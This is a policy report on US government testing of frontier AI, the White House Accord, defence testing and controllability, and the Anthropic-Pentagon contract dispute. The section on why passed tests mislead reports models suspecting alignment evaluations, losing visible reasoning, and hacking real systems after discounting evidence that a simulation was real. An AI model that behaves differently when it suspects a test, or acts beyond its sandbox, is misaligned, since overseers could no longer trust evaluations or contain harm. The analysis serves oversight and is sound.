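*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) counts the 30 days back from a model's planned release to trusted partners, which can come much earlier than its public release. Some news reports instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release. Anthropic released its Mythos model to partners first. Fortune (2026) reported that in early June only selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies, could use it, although Anthropic had just given another 150 organisations access. Officials may therefore have well over a month before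 the public gets a model. Their brief is narrow, however, because the order defines a covered model by its cyber abilities. A model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking might not qualify.

The order also rules out mandatory licensing. Its section on frontier models does not authorise the government to require a permit or prior clearance to develop or release a model.

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measurements or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Officials went through it with more than ten companies the next day. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), in the Chinese outlet Yicai, gives the fullest account of that meeting. The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights. Officials told the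 companies that they would not for now ask for tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download. That exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, because a developer who discovers a problem after release can correct or withdraw a closed model but cannot recall an open one.

The framework was still not public on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is a good case for keeping the cyber tests secret, since publishing them would help developers train for them and may help attackers. The case for keeping the procedure secret, such as who grants an extension or how a company disputes a finding, is much weaker. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used and to call for clear rules in law instead of changing directives.

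### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The June order concerned models, while the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, concerns how developers run themselves. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House's later statement lists xAI as SpaceX. Microsoft did not sign the accord.

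The Accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in detail in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists those dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Layer | Its task | Date agreed in December |
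|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use; stop it from getting into other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
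| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of the above and ensure that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Large banks organise their risk control in much the same way, for a similar reason: people who build a profitable product are poor judges of its dangers. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as recounted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). An internal team alone might have changed little, since insiders had already raised the alarm. The outside auditor and the board committee give insiders someone other than executives to warn. A director who has read an auditor's report will also find it harder to plead ignorance in a later lawsuit.

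The December dates commit the companies to less than the headlines suggested. A company can meet the deadline for an auditor by signing a contract on December 31, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The companies promised only to "aim" for a board meeting in January, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also write its own minimum standards, so two companies could both comply in January while monitoring quite different things.

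The Accord creates no regulatory requirements or fines, and no licence that officials could withdraw, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that broke it might still lose the confidence of customers or investors, and the administration could use other powers or ask Congress for a law, a possibility that the Accord itself mentions. California could also fine a company under SB 53 if the company wrote the Accord's controls into its published framework and then ignored them.

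Zuckerberg and Amodei, who both signed the Accord, called it "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). Zuckerberg said it aimed to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it more as a finished achievement, saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

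On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. This filled a gap, because in August three officials were sharing the lead on AI oversight and no single department was in charge of it. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson is one of the task force's vice chairs. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

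The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The second and third areas go beyond the June order, so the next framework may cover more than hacking.

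### Three designs for a tester

The task force will have to consider who should do the checking. Three designs are under discussion: a government body such as CAISI, private auditors licensed by the government, and a regulator funded and largely run by the industry. The table gives this report's own assessment of them.

| | Government tester | Licensed private auditors | Industry-run regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
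| Independence | Free of company money, but open to political pressure | Weak if the company chooses and pays its auditor | Depends on who sits on the board and who pays |
| Speed | Slow to expand; queues likely when several models arrive together | Fast, and can work inside a company all year | Fast once running, but needs time to set up |
| Staffing | Low salaries, but access to secret expertise | Competitive salaries; few qualified firms so far | Competitive salaries; most experts come from the companies |
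| Risk of capture | Moderate while companies can withdraw access | High without strict licensing | High, because so few companies would fund it |

Capture means that an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. A government tester is less exposed to capture than the others, but not immune. CAISI tests companies' models, but it is also the industry's main point of contact in the federal government, and under voluntary agreements a developer can stop cooperating. CAISI therefore has a reason to avoid offending developers. Political pressure could also make a government tester too harsh on a company. After the August ruling in Anthropic's favour, a company with a bad test result might reasonably wonder whether the result was politically motivated. A right of appeal would reduce that worry.

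Staffing is probably the harder problem. Few people can test a frontier model well, and the AI companies employ many of them. A government testing body can at least borrow specialists in codebreaking, pathogens or nuclear weapons from other agencies, which an auditing firm cannot easily do.

A public authority could license private auditors, and each developer would have to hire one, much as listed companies must hire accountants. The auditors could raise salaries and recruit without waiting for a public budget. They could also check things that a model test would miss, such as whether engineers ignored an alarm. However, a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid for their own ratings. The licensing authority could counter it by assigning auditors to companies, rotating them, and revoking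 the licence of a firm that misses an obvious fault. No federal authority yet licenses the auditors that the Accord's signatories are hiring. OpenAI has separately proposed writing annual audits into federal law, but a developer can release several models between audits.

The third design copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version on 14 July. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but later required for releasing a model in the United States. On 17 July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Bessent had helped to develop.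 Clayton, who heads the task force, knows FINRA well because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* gives the most careful critique of an AI regulator modeled on FINRA. It considers the form reasonable but argues that success depends on the details. Two of its three authors are former chief AI advisers or officers at NIST and the NSA. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry ones, yet critics worry that the public members acquire conflicts of interest over time. FINRA has also never produced findings that were national security secrets, whereas a body with early access to every leading developer's models would soon do so and become a prime target for spies. Allies may hesitate to accept tests from an American body that American companies fund.

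One proposal is to fund the standards that define "safe" and "tested" with neutral money, none of it from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, and evaluation would be separate from both. This would deal with the worst conflict of interest, because companies would not finance the rules that apply to them.

The small number of frontier AI developers is another difficulty for the FINRA model. FINRA oversees some 3,000 firms, so it can discipline one without threatening its own budget. An AI regulator might depend on six, and any of them could damage it by leaving or withholding staff. Brokers cannot leave FINRA so easily, because the law generally requires them to belong. An AI regulator would need mandatory membership early on, but Hassabis would add it only once the process had proved effective.

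A government tester seems best suited to testing for the most dangerous abilities, where secret knowledge matters and a private firm would be a weak point. Licensed auditors are better suited to checking a company's controls throughout the year. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends a similar division, in which companies test their own models, qualified outsiders assess them, and the government tests for the most serious risks.

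### Should testing be compulsory?

In that paper, published in December, Microsoft calls on governments to require testing of the most advanced models before release. It argues that these models may have unfamiliar abilities and poorly understood risks, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that others lack. It also wants legislators to decide in advance what officials may do if a test result is bad. Officials could first ask for more information, tests or safeguards, and then, if necessary, restrict the developer's access to computing power or allow stronger public control.

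A legal duty would solve the problem of access. The Council on Foreign Relations says companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, so testers can examine only what a company lets them see. A duty would also protect careful companies, because a rival could no longer release a month earlier by skipping the test. Anthropic goes further than Microsoft and supports a government power to block high-risk releases, according to 高. Both companies can afford a testing regime better than a start-up can, so the choice of threshold deserves close attention. Microsoft's call is still striking, because in August 高 had listed it with Meta and Nvidia among the opponents of early restrictions on models themselves.

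The administration defends voluntary cooperation mainly on grounds of speed and competition. In the June order, it promises to work "collaboratively with the private sector" and rejects "overly burdensome regulation". If every American release had to wait for a permit, Chinese developers would have more time to catch up, and American hospitals and banks would wait longer for tools that find security flaws in their software. Voluntary agreements are also easy to change. CAISI says it drafted its agreements to allow a rapid response to advances in AI, whereas Congress had not managed to pass a law on frontier developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

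CAISI has completed 40 evaluations through voluntary testing, some on models without their safeguards, which is more than most governments have managed with statutes. But competition is a weaker argument against mandatory testing than it looks, because a 30-day test takes 30 days whether it is voluntary or required. A law could set a firm time limit for testing and let the company release its model if the testers miss it.

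The present system may also be less voluntary than it appears. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that it amounts to "soft compliance", because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model. The government had already used export controls against Anthropic in June. If Ji is right, companies bear much of the burden of regulation without its protections, such as published criteria, deadlines for officials and court review. Some of them might then be better off with compulsory testing under a clear statute.

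### Why a passed test can mislead

A test result applies only to the model as it was tested. The developer may later retrain the model, connect it to new tools or let it work longer on each problem, and any of these can change what it does. Testers may also miss a dangerous ability because they have too little time or skill. The Council on Foreign Relations says that evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are.

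Rare failures are easy to miss even when a test is well designed. Suppose testers run 1,000 independent trials and see no dangerous behaviour. The true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a model that fails that often has a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 trials (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If users gave the model ten million similar tasks a day, it would fail about 30,000 times a day at that rate. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

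This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, an assumption that is becoming harder to defend. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend).

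The model's suspicion makes its good behaviour weaker evidence, because testers cannot tell whether it would have done the same with nobody watching. The figure does not show that the suspicion improved the model's behaviour, since a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it. In an invented example, officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous tendency, and they know that a model without one always passes the test. If a dangerous model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers their estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous model recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9%.

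Bad behaviour under test remains informative, since a model that misbehaves while suspecting a test may well do so elsewhere. Such suspicion also distorts tests of ability less than tests of conduct. A model that completes a difficult hack has shown it can do so, whether or not it suspected a test, although a poor result could mean that it did not try.

A model may also mistake a real environment for a test. In the four break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the instructions described a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A model that learns to treat the world as a test may take risks with real consequences, and a badly contained test can cause the harm it was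 meant to prevent.

Testers have relied partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, which lets them notice when it suspects a test. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that no other method can yet fully replace reading it. *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier study by institute researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on 25 expert interviews, treats the audit before deployment as one of three tasks, alongside monitoring a model in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. This is a reason for governments not to make release depend on a single examination. An agreement that also lets officials see monitoring data, retest a model after major changes and investigate failures would leave them less dependent on how the model behaved in the weeks when it had most reason to suspect a test.

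## Checking that a defence AI system can be controlled and switched off

A model that has passed a government's pre-release tests may still be unfit for a particular military job. Before accepting it, a defence ministry has to find out how well the whole system does that job, whether operators notice when it goes wrong, and whether they can stop it and carry on without it. The Pentagon does this in two stages, starting with developmental testing while engineers can still change the design, followed by operational testing in realistic conditions with the people who will use the system.

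*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) proposes a way to take frontier models through both stages. The ministry would set pass marks before testing starts, test the model in a controlled setting, move it gradually into real operations, and send it back to development if it fails. Pistillo and Stix are at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and might gain if the Pentagon required more evaluation. Still, most of their procedure uses steps the Pentagon already has.

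### Defining the job and setting the pass marks

A ministry first has to define the system's intended use, and for a general-purpose model it has to do this separately for each job. The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires staff to define the conditions in which an AI system will operate and to limit what it can do, for example by place, time or function. A ministry also has to decide which tasks to forbid. If it wants summaries of intelligence reports, it might restrict the model to certain languages and bar it from recommending targets.

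The next step is to choose the pass marks, and a bad choice can ruin a system. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only the share of attacks detected, training will push the detector towards false alarms, perhaps until it is useless in the field. A detector that took a sample every minute and wrongly raised the alarm on 1% of them would give about 14 false alarms a day, and soldiers would soon ignore it. Developers cannot set the right balance between missed attacks and false alarms alone, because only commanders know which mistakes they can tolerate.

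Pistillo and Stix want agencies to write acceptable failure rates into the test plan before testing begins, along with the number of tests, the time and resources, and the testers' access to the model. Otherwise, officials who have already spent the money and seen the results will be tempted to call them good enough. Pistillo and Stix concede that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for the most worrying kinds of misconduct. They would use the rates to identify what is clearly intolerable, with stricter rates for more sensitive uses, possibly zero for warfighting. Because no test can prove a rate of zero, the plan has to specify how many trials the model must complete without a failure.

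The table shows what a plan for the intelligence-summary system might contain. All the figures are invented.

| What the ministry checks | Pass mark | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At most 1 summary in 1,000 gets an important fact wrong | 5,000 reports new to the developer, with no more than one such error |
| Detection | Analysts catch 90% of errors | Testers plant errors during normal shifts |
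| Disengagement | The duty officer cuts the model off within 60 seconds | 300 unannounced drills without a failure |
| Fallback | Analysts produce urgent summaries by hand within 30 minutes | A full day with the system off |
| Reversion | Staff restore the last approved version within an hour | Testers install a deliberately faulty update |

Only the first row concerns the model alone. The others also test the people and procedures around it, which a developer's own tests are unlikely to cover.

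### Testing in development

Under the Pentagon's guidebook, testers should apply the governable principle by finding and diagnosing undesired behaviour, estimating the system's potential for more of it, evaluating how well people and the system work together, and assessing the means of disengaging the system.

The guidebook also calls for measuring average and worst-case performance separately. A conventional test plan samples some conditions and assumes that performance changes smoothly between them. This works for most of an aircraft's flight envelope, and engineers know from physics to expect sudden changes near the speed of sound. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where sudden changes will occur. A slightly different input can produce a very different output, and failures can occur anywhere in the normal range of use. The Department of Defense therefore recommends that testers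 also search for failures, using the result of each test to choose the next.

Switching a system off can be dangerous if nothing takes over, for instance when it is steering a vehicle. One solution is runtime assurance, which pairs the AI model with a backup, either a simpler but more dependable system or a person. A monitor continuously selects which of the two to use. It might switch to the backup when an input is unlike anything in the model's training data, or when a tiny change to the input would alter the model's answer.

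This arrangement adds parts that can fail. Testers have to check that the monitor detects problems in time, that the switch works in both directions, and that the alternative can do the job. If a person takes over, testers also need to consider fatigue, attention, reaction time and lack of practice. For example, an analyst who hasn't written a summary by hand for a year may no longer do it well.

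Testers should also check whether the safeguards around a model, such as monitoring and human approval for important actions, would limit the harm if the model misbehaved.

### Moving into real operations

Pistillo and Stix think only models that do well in development should go on to operational testing. The first operational tests should take place where mistakes would do little harm, with the model given few permissions, only unclassified information and a job such as automating documents. The ministry would then increase the risk step by step. The intelligence system could start with press reports, move on to old classified reports that analysts already know well, and reach live intelligence last.

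When a model does something worrying in operations, testers can record the circumstances and rerun the case thousands of times in development to see what the model might have done next. This is sensible because they can't learn much about how often a fault occurs from one strange answer in the field.

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the US Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI, requires testers to withhold some test data from the developer, including examples unlike those in the training data. Testers also assess whether users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They support ways to control the system once it is in service, including automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

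As issued in December 2024, however, the manual does not apply to generative AI, which includes large language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. These exclusions cover the models that frontier developers sell. The Pentagon promised to update the manual when test procedures for these technologies matured. Two months later, the Pentagon's developmental guidebook described the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". Officials can still follow the manual's procedure for a language model, but the manual does not require them to.

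The manual's requirements may also be hard to meet with a frontier model. Programme managers must get testers access to training data and technical specifications, which frontier developers guard as trade secrets. Without the training data, testers cannot confirm that a model was not trained on the test questions, so their best protection is to write new questions and keep them secret.

Pistillo and Stix's most practical idea is to make the next contract depend on passing. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop prototypes under "other transaction" agreements, which leave most contract terms open to negotiation. A company can receive a follow-on production contract if an official decides that its prototype met the "success metrics" in the agreement. Pistillo and Stix would include acceptable failure rates in those metrics, so a developer whose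 model failed too often would not get a production contract.

This gives the ministry leverage just when the company most wants a large order, and it requires no new law. It also lets the ministry set standards for custom military models, which the public and outside researchers may never see. But the metrics can include subjective judgements, and officials in a hurry could agree to ones that are easy to meet. A ministry with few suppliers to choose from may also hesitate to fail one. A production contract can last for years, during which the developer will replace the model several times, so the ministry would need to repeat the tests for each new version.

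### What 3,000 clean trials prove

As with the 1,000 trials described earlier, a test record with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, the limit after *n* independent trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*, so a system that completes 3,000 trials without a failure could still fail about 0.1% of the time. If the armed forces used it 100,000 times a day, it could fail up to about 100 times a day.

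The test can continue after a few failures if the plan allows for them and sets a larger number of trials in advance.

| Failures during the test | Trials needed to rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,750 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |
| 3 | About 7,750 |

Testers cannot fix a fault halfway through and keep counting. The repaired system may behave differently, so its count starts again at zero.

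The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent, which they rarely are. To save time, testers may write 100 scenarios and run each one 30 times. If a system that handles a scenario once nearly always handles it again, the 3,000 trials provide little more information than 100. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 3%, or up to 3,000 failures a day instead of 100. New scenarios are therefore much more informative than repeats, although repeats help to show whether the system's behaviour varies.

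Failures in use are not independent either. An enemy who finds an input that fools the system will use it repeatedly, so a hundred failures that may be tolerable when spread over a day and a hundred units could all fall on one unit in one battle.

The other assumption is that the test resembles real use. If 1% of real uses take place under enemy jamming, which the testers left out, and the system fails in half of those, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, or 500 failures a day. It could still pass any number of trials without jamming. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns that conditions in operations can differ from those in field tests, which can undermine a safety case that relies on testing alone. The armed forces can include jamming in an exercise, but they cannot anticipate everything an enemy will try.

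AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, make these assumptions even less reliable. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists several assumptions of conventional testing that may not hold for agents, including that testers can specify the inputs, that the system's connections to other systems stay fixed, that its behaviour is repeatable, and that old test evidence remains valid.

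The 0.1% figure is therefore closer to a best case than a forecast. A ministry can still use it to reject a system, because one that fails too often in friendly conditions is unlikely to do better in hostile ones. To accept a system, the ministry also needs evidence from its use. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) similarly argues that exhaustive testing is infeasible when behaviour varies with inputs and conditions, which makes monitoring throughout a system's life more important. Human review can also reduce the number of failures that get through, from 100 a day to 10 if analysts catch 90% of errors, so the invented plan tests the analysts as well.

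### What NATO requires of its own bodies and of Allies

NATO leaves most testing to its members. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board helps put the six principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person to the board from government, academia, business or civil society. According to NATO, the board produces toolkits for responsible AI, guides their use within NATO, and gives members a place to share what works.

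The people who lead AI projects in NATO's own bodies must periodically assess whether they are following the principles. These bodies must also comply with a planned certification standard for responsible AI once NATO issues it. For Allies, all of this is voluntary, including using the toolkits and adopting the standard.

NATO had not issued the standard by November 2024, when the British Ministry of Defence wrote that the board was still developing it. NATO's own undated account of the board also refers to the standard in the future tense. A supplier or official who wants to rely on the standard should first ask NATO whether it has been issued.

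The standard will cover process, so a certificate would mainly show that a project followed the right steps. It would not replace a drill in which an operator tries to stop the system. Self-assessment is also weak evidence, because project leaders have an interest in a good result. The board's published functions do not include approving or stopping systems, and NATO has told it not to create "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid adoption of AI. The board can still help smaller Allies, which may lack the staff to write their own test procedures.

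### British and American rules compared

NATO's measures are optional for its members, so national rules matter more. The British rules of November 2024 apply to AI throughout defence. The best-known American rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers only weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

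| | British rules | US Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Nearly all defence AI, including language models for personnel work; low-risk office tools are exempt | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons; cyber capabilities and unarmed systems are exempt |
| Role of people | "context-appropriate human involvement" | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| Approval | Depends on risk: from a single defence organisation up to ministers | Three senior officials before development and three before fielding, for weapons that need senior review |
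| Stopping a system | Staff must withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until the right level has reviewed it | Trained operators must have clear procedures for deactivating functions |
| After changes | Staff test both old and new behaviour | Testers check that safety features still work; a substantial change can require a new senior review |
| Flexibility | Staff can adapt rules they cannot meet, if they assess and manage the risk | Several exemptions, and a waiver for urgent military need |

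The American directive is stricter within its narrow scope. Before a weapon enters service, the senior officials must verify that operators can understand its controls, that someone will monitor changes in how and where it works, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request further input from an operator. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is a handbook for testing such systems.

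The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding when and where to activate a weapon, without approving each shot. Many weapons are also exempt from the senior review. For example, a system that defends a base against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision is exempt if it does not target people.

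Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the waiver and for leaving key terms ambiguous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to undergo it. Either no project had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers.

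The British rules fit frontier models better than the American directive does, because armed forces will often use them for analysis, planning and software rather than in weapons. A model that summarises intelligence falls under the British rules but outside the American directive, even if an officer later chooses targets from its summaries. The British rules also require special attention for AI in weapons and for novel or contentious uses, however small the budget.

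Each major British defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send the ministry's leadership an annual statement on AI ethics, backed by auditable evidence. All of them had made the appointment by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, which summarises the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Other requirements are harder to meet, and in its 2024 rules the ministry called many of them an "aiming point or ideal end state" because the tools to meet them were still in development.

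The British rules also address a problem that every ally faces when it buys an American model. The ministry must have as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds, and it may have to do more testing of its own if the supplier's evidence falls short. Staff should also check whether foreign export controls could stop Britain from maintaining, modifying or operating the system. If a risk is too great to assess or tolerate, the ministry must not adopt the AI. That rule will be hard to apply if other armed forces already use the system.

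Neither country lets a body outside government veto a system. In both, the people who approve a system belong to the organisation that wants it, though the most senior of them are less attached to any one project than the team that built it.

### What the Pentagon changed in January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes it as one of three memoranda that, together with a speech by Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 January, set an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed.

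Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department employs securely and within the law, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He rejected "equitable AI", although "equitable" had been one of the Pentagon's five AI principles since 2020. "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars," he said. The "any lawful use" clause makes the same demand a contract term by letting the military use a model for any purpose the law allows.

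The new definition does not mention the ability to detect unintended behaviour or to switch a system off, but this does not by itself remove the duty to test for them. Directive 3000.09 sets out the governable principle in full, and the 2024 manual instructs operational testers to evaluate systems against all five principles. Both documents remain in force until the Pentagon amends them. The White House's June memorandum, which demands "controllability", also supports this reading.

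The emphasis on speed may have more effect than the definition. A test team with a short deadline can drop the disengagement drills because nobody notices they are missing until something goes wrong. "Objectively truthful" is also hard to turn into a pass mark, whereas a tester can time how long an operator takes to stop a system. Congress could make some of these duties harder to drop by writing them into law. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval does not make them law.

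## Defence contracts and the dispute over who decides how a model is used

A defence ministry tests a model to learn whether it can do a job and whether people can stop it. The contract determines whether the ministry may use the model for that job and what each side can do if they disagree. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on two uses of Anthropic's model, Claude. The Pentagon then excluded the company from its supply chain under two laws. By the end of September, one federal court had ruled against the government under the first law and another had ruled for it under the second.

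### What a contract has to settle

A defence AI contract has to settle at least four things: which uses it permits, who may update the model, what the supplier can see, and how either side can leave. The compromises in the last column are suggestions, not standard practice.

| Choice | What a ministry usually wants | What a supplier usually wants | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Anything lawful | A list of forbidden uses | A few precise limits, and a named official who interprets them |
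| Updates | No change without its approval; the right to modify the model | Freedom to retire old versions; secrecy about its methods | The ministry tests each version and can keep the old one for a fixed time |
| Visibility | No outside view of operations | Enough to detect misuse and faults | The ministry monitors use and reports faults without secret details |
| Exit | Time to switch, and help with the move | Freedom to stop supplying | A notice period during which the supplier still supports the model |

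A contract can list the allowed uses, list the forbidden ones, or allow every lawful use. Anthropic listed forbidden uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, illustrates what Claude might do in warfare with a system that identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches a weapon, all without human involvement.

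The Pentagon wants to be able to update AI systems with or without the contractor's help, which requires intellectual property rights. In August 2025 it published a guide to obtaining those rights, and within five months it was in dispute with Anthropic, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. To retrain a frontier model, a defence ministry would need the weights, powerful computers and engineers who know how to do it, as well as legal rights.

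A supplier that can see how customers use its model can detect faults and breaches of contract, but armed forces have good reason to hide their operations from a company. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it had no direct way to tell whether anyone was breaking its rules.

An Anthropic executive once questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had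 already assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. If the contract had named one person on each side to handle such questions, the executive's question might not have been misunderstood and treated as evidence of a security threat.

### "Any lawful use" and the case for supplier limits

In his memorandum of 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth told officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services. The clause overrides any limits in the developer's own policy.

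The best argument for the clause is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argued in court that decisions about the conduct of war belong with officials who answer to the president and the people. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

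There is also a practical argument against letting developers set the limits. The Pentagon buys from several developers, and contractors build those developers' models into larger products. If every developer had its own list of forbidden uses, an officer planning an operation would need to know which models were in which product and what each list contained. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed definition, so the officer might also have to guess how a company would interpret it. Michael declared that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. No commander would want a mission to depend on such a call, though the California court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

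Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous warfare mainly by citing reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such use, given how grave a mistake could be. Developers know a lot about how their models fail, and makers of engines and ammunition also tell armed forces what their products cannot safely do.

The limit on surveillance depends more on a judgement about the law. Anthropic believed that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency may be able to lawfully buy records about millions of people from data brokers. It once lacked the staff to read and combine them all, but a model could do so. Restricting a model to "lawful" uses can also be a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government's lawyers often decide what the law permits, sometimes in secret. The Pentagon's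 rules on autonomous weapons are a department policy that allows waivers, and the Pentagon can rewrite them without asking Congress.

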